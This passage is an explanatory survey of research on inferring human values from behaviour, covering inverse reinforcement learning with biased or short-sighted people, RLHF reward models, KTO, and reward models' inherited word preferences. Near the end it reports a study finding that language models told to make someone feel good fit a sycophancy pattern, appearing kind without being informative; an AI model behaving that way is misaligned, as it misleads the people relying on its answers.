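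Long-term plans also make values hard to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. One that models her actual goal could predict all of them, but would be less accurate overall if it got a few small details wrong. Engineers who choose the more accurate program might therefore keep the one that is wrong about her values.

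Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable but not certain that the way she works would reveal her goal, and that a program that understood the goal would better predict how she works. For example, the best language models of the time treated a sentence as a chain of words, and they predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure that linguists describe. The data may also leave out the goal. A website can record every evening that a student spends on course notes, but not the exam she passes or the job she gets afterwards.

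Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One program assumed that she planned optimally apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort. When she finished, it attributed all her behavior to randomness, and its estimate of how much she valued finishing returned roughly to where it had started. Another program allowed for the possibility that she gave extra weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

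### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model of human error distorts inferred values, for a wide range of biases. They simulated people because experimenters can't give a volunteer a particular bias or independently check what the volunteer values.

A perfectly rational planner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time to make eight irrational planners. One made random errors, one misjudged how much control it had over chance events, and one was too optimistic or too pessimistic. Another weighed losses and gains unequally, and another valued the best moment of an experience instead of the total. The remaining three were short-sighted in different ways.

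When the program had a correct model of the bias and enough behaviour to learn from, seven of the eight biases could make rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was the unequal treatment of losses and gains. Each of the seven helped only at certain strengths, and many other strengths made inference harder.

Irrational choices can be informative because they vary more with what a person values. A rational person always takes a prize worth 2 over a prize worth 1, and would still take it if it were worth 4, so her choice doesn't show how much more she values it. A Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 takes the larger prize 73% of the time when it is worth 2 and 95% of the time when it is worth 4. Short-sightedness can also make choices more informative. In the maze, a far-sighted player goes for the ten points whether the near prize is worth one point or nothing.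 The player who looks two steps ahead stops for the near prize only if she values it, so her choice reveals more about that prize, though nothing about the far one.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The driver had one of four possible sets of values. When it planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same whatever it valued, and the program gave the true values an average probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When it planned only three steps ahead, a driver that cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, and the average rose to 50%. Both averages are geometric means calculated from the study's scores.

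The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues scored programs by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true values, so lower scores are better. In the maze, if the far prize is really worth 10, the program whose estimate stays at one half scores 0.69, while the one that ends at 1 in 5,900 scores 8.7. In the simulations, too, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour, and the harm from this mistake was much larger than the differences between the biases themselves.

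An approximately correct model was often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random noise, and so did a program that mistook one type of short-sightedness for another. But the strength can still matter. If the program in the maze assumed the player looked three steps ahead, it would rightly learn nothing about the far prize, but if it assumed four steps, it would again infer that the prize was worthless.

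### How close does the model have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees nearly correct values. They measured the mismatch between the person and the model by their divergence, which in any one situation is

divergence = sum over actions of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is how often the person takes an action and q is how often the model predicts it. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and about 0.017 if Maya buys on 95% of evenings and the model predicts 90%.

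Their first theorem, which covers continuous actions such as turning a dial, is discouraging. For any assumed model and any record of actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and is more likely to take the recorded actions than any others. Yet the program's estimate of that person's values has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In the proof, this person has a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a person might like low settings on a dial that runs from 0 to 1, but be a billion times likelier than the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth of the top. She would still land in that range less than once in a thousand tries, so her behaviour as a whole would hardly differ from what the model predicts. But if the only recorded setting comes from that range, the program infers that she likes high settings.

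Hong and colleagues consider such a case contrived and unlikely in practice, and I agree. The proof extends to longer records by adding a quirk at each recorded setting, but the longer the record, the less likely a person with those quirks would be to produce it.

Their second theorem limits the error:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

This holds under a condition called strong log-concavity. As the value of something rises, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but once it starts to become less likely, it can't become more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla. The condition also requires behaviour to respond noticeably to changes in value, and c measures the weakest response. Under this condition, every reduction in divergence lowers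 the limit on the error.

Even sensible behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which a number θ between 0 and 10 sets the rewards. Moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and the best alternative is worth 6. Moving up is therefore best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The short-sighted player in the maze also breaks the condition, because changing the value of the far prize has no effect on what she does.

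Even when the guarantee applies, it can be very weak. Suppose the player is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1 and the far prize may be worth as much as 10. At that value she takes it almost every time, so a slightly different value would hardly change her behaviour, and c can be at most about 0.00012. A divergence of only 0.01 would then allow an average squared error of about 160, which corresponds to an error of almost 13 points on a prize worth at most 10.

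The results of their experiments were more encouraging. In three simulated grids, players could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and had a 30% chance of moving in a direction they hadn't chosen. Some players underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The program allowed for neither bias, but small divergences between its model of the players and their actual behavior produced only small errors in its estimate of what the goal was worth.

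Hong and colleagues got similar results in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their program had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. They tested simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning, and then recorded ten people playing. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a model to imitate these players, then varied the program's assumed pilot from a near-perfect one to the imitation itself. The program's error in locating the pad shrank as the assumed pilot became more like the imitation.

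This is some evidence that small mismatches don't usually cause disasters, but each task had only one unknown number. Hong and colleagues also improved the assumed pilot by mixing in the behaviour they wanted it to match. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model but not others may not progress as steadily.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that hold whatever a person values. They began in 2022 with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and extended the work two years later. For a program that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, their main results are:

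| What the program gets wrong | What it is still sure to get right |
|---|---|
| How random the person's errors are (beta) | The ranking of all plans |
| The pattern of errors, if the best action is still the most common | The best action in each situation |
| The discount rate, by any amount | No useful guarantee |
| What the person's actions lead to, by any amount | No useful guarantee |

An error in beta doesn't change the ranking, because it only multiplies all the values by the same number. A different pattern of errors can change it. Suppose a man values tea at 3, juice at 2 and coffee at 1, but out of habit he chooses tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 10%. The program correctly infers that he likes tea best, but it ranks coffee above juice, so it would bring him the wrong drink if the tea ran out. If Maya is tempted, she fails even the weaker condition, because what she does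 most often in the evening is not what is best for her. A program that assumes people always choose optimally has no guarantee under any mismatch.

The result about discounting is more surprising. In 2022, Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error in the discount rate would make only a small difference. By 2024, they had proved that there is no such guarantee. Suppose a woman takes 1 point today instead of an investment. She counts next year's points at 95% of their value, but the program assumes 94%. Her choice would make sense to the program if the investment cost 940 points now and paid 1,000 next year:

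−940 + 0.94 × 1,000 = 0

But at her real discount rate, the same investment would be worth

−940 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 10

A helper that used these inferred rewards with her real discount rate would choose the investment that she turned down.

A program that is wrong about what actions lead to can infer the opposite of what a person values. Suppose that on a slippery floor, pressing "right" moves a player straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with a chance of one third. One player gets 3 points for moving straight right and nothing for the diagonals. Another loses 3 points for moving straight right and gains 3 for either diagonal. Both expect 1 point from pressing "right", so they press it equally often. A program that models the floor as dry will infer that both like moving straight right, although the second player wants to avoid it.

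These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found an upper limit on the error that shrinks as the mistake in the discount rate shrinks. The results differ because Hong and colleagues made the assumption, which they admitted was strong, that a single reward function fits the data best. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that no model of behaviour makes the reward unique. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because values of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite actions.

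However, Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case. The investment example works only because the program treats a loss of 940 points as plausible when the woman was choosing whether to take 1 point. A program that treated such large hidden amounts as unlikely might do well. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions could avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains.

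*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behaviour alone as highly brittle when the model of the person is wrong, and recommends also collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more hopeful result for people who behave, in every environment, as if they had values close to their real ones. Rewards learned from such a person work about as well in a new environment as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data.

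The player in the maze acts as if the ten points were worthless when they are four steps away, but goes straight for them when they are two steps away. No single set of values close to hers explains both choices.

Simple models can still work well when people understand their options and soon feel the results of their choices. Unlike a smoker, a driver who chooses a bad road finds out the same day. Rawat and Rust report that Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the recommended routes improved by 16% to 24% on the measure of quality used.

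## Can an AI system learn how people err?

A designer who knows roughly how people err, but not how much, can have a program estimate that part of the model from behaviour. Leaving more of the model to be learned builds in fewer wrong assumptions, but it also allows more combinations of values and errors to fit the same behaviour. If the whole model is left open, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies, and any values fit. To check whether a program has learned the model correctly, researchers need to know the right answer, and they have taken it from quite different sources.

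### A few blanks to fill in

Evans and colleagues supply most of the psychology themselves. One of their examples is a person much like Maya, who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Their program assumes that such a person may discount the future hyperbolically:

value now = value on arrival ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1, and a naive diner values a doughnut at 6 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 11. One doughnut shop is three steps away. The café is five steps away, and the path to it passes a second, identical doughnut shop after four steps. At the start, the nearest doughnut counts as 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and the café as 11 ÷ 6 = 1.8, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the second shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café, now one step away, as 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5, so she goes into the shop. A sophisticated diner would foresee this and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

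Perfect planning can't explain the naive diner's walk, because a perfect planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. The program compares many possible diners by how well each explains the path, much as Baker and colleagues' onlooker compares possible goals. If k and the value of the doughnut were already known, and there were no noise, only a café worth between 9 and 12 would explain both of her decisions.

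The program also allows for ignorance. If a diner takes the longer route to the café and passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts. She may also have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a related method, by Gong and Zhang, that infers both a person's rewards and her false beliefs about what her actions lead to.

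Nobody can check what an invented diner wants, so Evans and colleagues used the judgments of human volunteers as the standard. The volunteers and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations for the diner's route. When the diner ended up at the doughnut shop two times out of three, 54% of 50 volunteers thought she preferred the café, close to the program's estimate of 0.59. But the reported margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations, and they name finding a different standard as a priority.

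### People who plan partway

Some bad routes come from poor planning rather than temptation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a player who wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key works only once. She searches for a route until she reaches a limit on her effort, which varies at random. She then follows the partial route and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

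The observing program keeps many guesses, each made up of a gem and a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit that move. It extends a guessed plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so unlike the usual Boltzmann method, it doesn't have to work out the best action in every possible position beforehand.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten games, six of them with poor or failed plans, and judged which gem the player was trying to get. The program's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann program. For example, when a player turns back for a key she had neglected, people infer that she wants a gem behind a second door, but the Boltzmann program treats the reversal as largely random and keeps its earlier guess.

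Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the program on games played by five people, so they could check its guesses against the players' actual goals. Three quarters of the way through a game, its first choice of gem was right 79% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the model to include slips of the hand and confused goals. In one example, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer". People conclude that she means "pear", but a Boltzmann program rates "reap" as more likely because it is fewer moves away. In another, a player uses her only key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and gets stuck at the second. People still recognise that she wanted the red gem, while the Boltzmann program gives more probability to a yellow gem that she can reach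 without a key.

The extended model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people). Alanqary and colleagues chose every model's settings to maximise this correlation, but theirs still had the highest correlation under most other settings. Simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. Because the standard is again human judgement, the scores show that the program interprets players much as people do, including any misreadings that people share.

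The participants were poor at naming the errors. When Alanqary and colleagues asked them about the last games they had seen, they correctly identified slips of the hand in the block puzzle only 20% of the time, partly because they had forgotten the details. They had still inferred the goals well, so any model of error they used was probably largely implicit.

### Assuming only that people improve

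A designer can also make a much weaker assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from not choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero, an observer who always guesses that her favourite is the genre she watched last will do almost as well as she does.

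But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes the other genres. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices give no further evidence about whether she prefers comedies or westerns. If she is Boltzmann-rational, and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, she keeps watching all three. If beta is 1, watching 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns would imply that a thriller is worth about 0.7 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy about 1.1 more than a western. These figures depend entirely on the assumption about her errors, and they are wrong if, for example, she watches comedies only because her flatmate chooses them.

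### A network in place of the planner

Assuming a particular bias is also risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that accounts for impatience but not for this optimism might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

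Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces the moves a person would make. They could then infer the rewards behind observed moves by adjusting the network's reward input until its moves matched.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they couldn't do this without some assumptions. They assumed first that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows a perfect minimiser, so they tried two ways of excluding her:

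- **Some known rewards.** They gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It learned the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000.
- **A near-optimal start.** They gave the program no rewards, but first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. The program then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, on the assumption that people are not far from optimal.

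Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of people in small mazes. Some were impatient, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and half also made random errors. Shah and colleagues had set the true rewards themselves, so they could check the inferred rewards exactly. They computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

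| How the network learned to plan | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| From a simulated perfect planner only | 67% |
| From a simulated Boltzmann-rational planner only | 80% |
| From the person, with some known rewards | 90% |
| From the person, after a near-optimal start | 86% |
| From the person, with neither | 3% |

Learning a person's errors was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, both learned versions earned about 87% of the possible reward, while an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning earned 98%. The exact calculation also beat the learned versions for every biased person who made no random errors. It did far worse for some of the biased people who did make random errors, earning as little as 9%.

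Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future designers would need a middle ground between learning from data and using what is known about human biases. They did not report results for an exact calculation that assumes Boltzmann errors, which might have done better than both. Better networks should reduce the loss from imprecise planning, but the 3% in the last row has a different cause, since that program had no information to tell wants from errors.

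The same program predicted behaviour best. In new mazes, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% to 64% for the successful learned versions and 26% for the exact calculation. These figures are hard to compare exactly because several moves are often equally good. Still, a designer who chose the most accurate predictor would have picked the program whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

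Known rewards are hard to get outside a simulation, and Shah called the version that relies on them unrealistic in practice when Daniel Filan interviewed him in 2020. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly twice as much as one. That works only if people weigh chances in proportion, and the students in Zurich treated a 5% chance as roughly 10%. Shah also said in the interview that learning people's systematic biases now seemed less important to him, and that he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the safety of advanced AI.

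### What a driver fails to notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, returned to explicit psychology, but for a different kind of error. They assume that a driver plans well around the objects she has noticed and ignores the rest. She is likelier to notice things that matter to her trip, and each object costs her some effort. She may also be biased towards or against certain objects. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The probability that she notices a particular set of objects is proportional to

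exp(value of the resulting trip − number of objects + bias)

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice makes a driver's trip better by 5 and takes effort of 1, for a net gain of 4. An unbiased driver notices the ice about 98% of the time. A bias of −10 lowers the net gain to −6, and a driver with that bias notices the ice about once in 400 trips.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. For each driver, their program searched for the biases that made 125 observed short trips most probable. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but did poorly with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was 100, so if overlooking one meant a certain crash, even a driver with a bias of −50 would gain 49 by noticing it, and would therefore behave as though she had no bias.

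They also tested whether a standard program could explain the behavior of a driver who overlooks ice by attributing unusual wants to her. The program could model her as enjoying driving on ice, discounting the future and making random errors. The best fit was still an erratic driver who sometimes missed her destination and mostly used one of two ice patches, whereas the original driver had crossed both about equally often. A bad fit like this can be a sign to a designer that the assumed psychology is wrong, although a program with a wider choice of wants might have fitted better.

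In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The surrounding cars followed the paths of real vehicles, but a trained network drove the car under study. The researchers had again chosen the true values of the biases themselves. They also gave the program the drivers' goals, so it had to infer only the biases. They leave inferring both together to later work.

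As the parked cars show, some situations hide an error completely. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance which tasks will reveal how far ahead a person plans and how much she can hold in memory. Suppose she is equally likely to plan one, two or three steps ahead. A task that only separates one-step planners from the other two kinds removes, on average, 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while a task on which all three kinds act alike removes none. They tested the method on simulated players with known limits and found that no single task was best for every purpose. A psychologist can choose such tasks for a volunteer, but a program that learns from someone's daily life has to use whatever situations arise.

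### Giving biased answers less weight

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, using a Boltzmann formula with the same beta for every judgement. Some of those judgements are plainly wrong. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

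Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgement its own beta. A second language model acts as a judge. It estimates the probability, D, that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula then reduces beta as D rises:

beta = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

In their main experiment, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.4, so a choice with a D of 0.3 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a beta of 0.05.

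The experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to a correct answer and a biased one, and the training data marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On new questions, the model trained with varying betas chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 2% after standard training with a fixed beta.

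Standard training did so badly because it follows the majority, and the majority was wrong on every question. With the betas above, three biased labels together count for about 0.14, against 0.95 for the one correct label. When the labels were evenly split, the method reached 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for standard training. With five biased labels to one correct label, the method still reached 53.5%.

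These results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias where the judge could tell the biased answer from the correct one more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those kinds. A stronger judge may not need this correction, since a stronger one they used on a smaller set of 205 questions was right 98% of the time.

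Horter and colleagues constructed the biased labels themselves instead of collecting them from human annotators, and took the correct answers from the datasets. In the larger dataset, they treated the option that scored least biased on the dataset's own measure as correct, and the most biased option as the human error. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can undo errors that somebody has already defined. Real annotators also disagree for reasons that aren't errors, and a judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias and give it less weight.

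Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They defend this by saying they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in Linda's case, because the laws of probability settle the answer. But their list of biases that can distort people's judgements also includes a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. A judge that applied this to Maya would give little weight to her evening purchase and full weight to her morning decision to lock the packet away. Whoever wrote the list would therefore have decided in advance which of her choices should count more.

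## Do language models learn human values without an explicit model of motives?

Horter and colleagues adjusted beta within reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models to give answers that people prefer. The method contains a very small model of how people choose, although it may appear to learn values without a model of motivation because it includes no theory of temptation, habit or false belief.

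### Training from human feedback

Developers begin with a network that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They usually train it further on examples of good answers, then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the first network to write answers that score highly without departing too far from how it wrote before.

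The reward model learns its scores through a formula for how people choose:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−beta × (reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula's predictions match people's judgements as closely as possible. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot how to stop smoking. Answer A describes methods that work, and answer B praises her for asking. If 80 out of 100 people prefer A and beta is 1, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(80 ÷ 20), or about 1.39.

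Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that the last step of training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(strength × reward)

If the language model originally gave answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of A and a strength of 1 would make it give each answer half the time. With the same gap, a strength of 3 would raise A to 94%. The finished model therefore depends on what it learned from text as well as on people's judgements.

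In the terms used for Maya, the reward function is implicit in a network that nobody can read, and the planner is a single explicit line. The planner assumes that each answer has one value to the person judging it, and that people make random errors, mostly when two answers are close in value. It leaves out what the person believed, whether she was tired and whether she would still agree with her judgement the next day. If most people prefer praise to useful advice, the reward model will score praise higher, whatever their reasons.

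The formula also can't distinguish error from disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer blunt answers and 40% always prefer gentle ones. A reward model trained on their pooled judgements would score blunt answers higher by log(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap from annotators who all slightly preferred blunt answers but chose gentle ones by mistake 40% of the time.

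Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model. This method uses the same formula, and so keeps the assumption about how people choose, but it defines an answer's reward as the change in the logarithm of the answer's probability since training began, multiplied by a constant.

### Outcomes, regret and prospect theory

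Researchers have tried replacing this small model with others. When people compare short clips of a robot or a simulated vehicle instead of written answers, programs usually assume that they favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best that was possible:

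regret = best achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best achievable from the end)

Suppose one driver starts in a traffic jam, where she can achieve at most 2, and drives as well as she can. She loses 3 during the clip but ends where she can still gain 5, so her regret is 2 − (−3 + 5) = 0. Another driver starts on an open road, where he can achieve at most 10. He wastes time, loses 2 and ends where he can still gain 8, so his regret is 10 − (−2 + 8) = 4. With a beta of 1, the usual formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer his clip because he lost less, while the regret formula predicts that 98% will prefer hers because she drove better.

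Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's judgements better than total reward did in a simple simulated delivery task. Their later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examined what happens when people judge by regret but the program is designed as if they judged by total reward. The program then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, and uses this as the reward. They concluded that this error does little harm if designers avoid one particular pitfall, which helps explain why the usual method works well in practice even though it describes people's judgements poorly. But how an action compares with the alternatives depends on the setting, so these scores are a less reliable guide to what a person would want in a different one.

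In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to fit the formula rather than improve the formula to fit people. In three studies, they showed people the quantities that a formula depends on, trained them to judge by a particular formula, or reworded the question. All three methods had significant effects. The researchers intended to change how people turned their values into judgements, not the values themselves.

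This resembles teaching annotators to use a measuring instrument properly, and it could reduce errors without a richer model of human psychology. However, researchers can show someone the total reward or regret of a clip only if they already know the rewards, as they do in an artificial game. Training annotators and rewording the questions don't require known rewards, but they raise a different problem where values are in dispute. Asking how Maya would feel tomorrow and asking what she wants now may each produce consistent answers, with one set favouring Maya as she will be tomorrow and the other favouring her as she is now.

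Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues put some psychology into the training formula itself in *KTO* (2024), whose title stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Their method doesn't need comparisons, only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable. For a desirable answer, the formula is

value = weight × logistic(beta × (reward − reference point))

The reward is again the change in the logarithm of the answer's probability, and the reference point is roughly how far the model's answers have moved overall. For an undesirable answer, the reward is subtracted from the reference point instead. If the weight and beta are both 1, raising a desirable answer's reward from the reference point to 1 above it adds 0.23 to the answer's value, but raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.07. The curve flattens in the same way for losses, as in prospect theory. Developers can also give undesirable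 answers a larger weight, so that losses count for more than gains. The method doesn't use prospect theory's distorted probabilities.

In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed methods based on comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that earlier methods also worked partly because their formulas happened to share features with prospect theory. They add that no single formula is best in every setting, so the results are better evidence that KTO is a useful training method than that a particular account of what annotators feel is correct.

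Horter and colleagues' method and KTO also treat human biases in opposite ways. Horter and colleagues try to remove the influence of biases from people's judgements, whereas KTO aims for answers that people will value as they perceive them, even if loss aversion affects that perception. Better test scores can't show which goal is right.

### What a reward model inherits from text

Judgements are only part of what shapes a reward model. Developers usually build one by modifying a language model, which has already learned from far more text than any collection of judgements contains. To test how much the original language model matters, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They posed questions that called for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and had each reward model score every word or word fragment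 in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

An earlier test by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same judgements. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern across 54 versions of the questions. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Among the ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions, Gemma's reward models had an average of five words about relationships and none about achievement, while Llama's had an average of 3.67 about relationships and 2.33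 about achievement.

To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. They treated one as though it were the result of training the other on human feedback, and worked out what reward would have produced the change:

implied reward = log(probability in Llama ÷ probability in Gemma)

On its own, this formula exaggerates differences between words that both models are very unlikely to produce. A meaningless fragment with a probability of one in a billion in Llama and one in a trillion in Gemma would score 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by the average of the two probabilities. If "Freedom" had a probability of 40% in one model and 10% in the other, it would score 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35, while the fragment would score almost zero. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored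 higher than "Love".

They also trained their own reward models on identical judgements. With a collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 comparisons from another collection removed most of the gap. The same amount did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family of language models. One pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

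A one-word answer is a crude measure of values, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may not change a chatbot's advice about cigarettes. But the two reward models trained on the same judgements differed, so people's judgements can't be the only source of the models' values. Where the judgements provide little information about a case, a reward model has to rely on what the network learned earlier. So when developers choose a language model to build on, they are also making a choice about values, even if they choose it for its performance.

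### A theory of politeness

A theory of human motivation can also help researchers describe a finished language model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a theory of how people tell each other unwelcome truths. Someone has baked a terrible cake and asks what you thought. According to the theory, you want to be informative, to be kind and to give a certain impression of how honest and kind you are. You choose a remark according to

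value of a remark = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × impression

and follow the Boltzmann rule, so better remarks are more likely. A remark's informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener correctly works out your opinion, and its kindness is how many stars the listener will think you gave the cake.

Suppose you think the cake deserves one star. If you say "terrible", the listener has an 80% chance of working this out and expects 1.2 stars on average. If you say "not amazing", the chance is 30% and the average is 2.4 stars. Suppose also that you ignore the impression you give. If the weight on being informative, a, is 0.7 and the weight on being kind, b, is 0.3, "terrible" is worth about 0.2 and "not amazing" about −0.1, so you would say "terrible". If the weights are reversed, "terrible" is worth about 0.8 and "not amazing" about 1.3, so you would say "not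 amazing". Psychologists had already found that people who are trying to be both informative and kind use more of these indirect remarks when the truth is bad.

Murthy and colleagues gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same stories, with eight possible remarks to choose from, and estimated the weights that best fitted the models' answers. When instructed to be informative, kind or both, the models shifted in the expected directions but more sharply than people do. Models that reasoned before answering projected more concern for being informative than those that didn't, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models were told to make someone feel good, their answers fitted a pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy, in which a speaker puts a lot of weight on appearing kind but little on actually being informative or kind.

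They also tracked the weights during training for eight combinations of model, judgements and training method, and found that they changed most in the first quarter. Models trained on judgements that emphasised harmlessness generally gave more weight to kindness, but Llama and Qwen stayed different even when trained on the same judgements. This agrees with Christian and colleagues' results from a very different kind of test.

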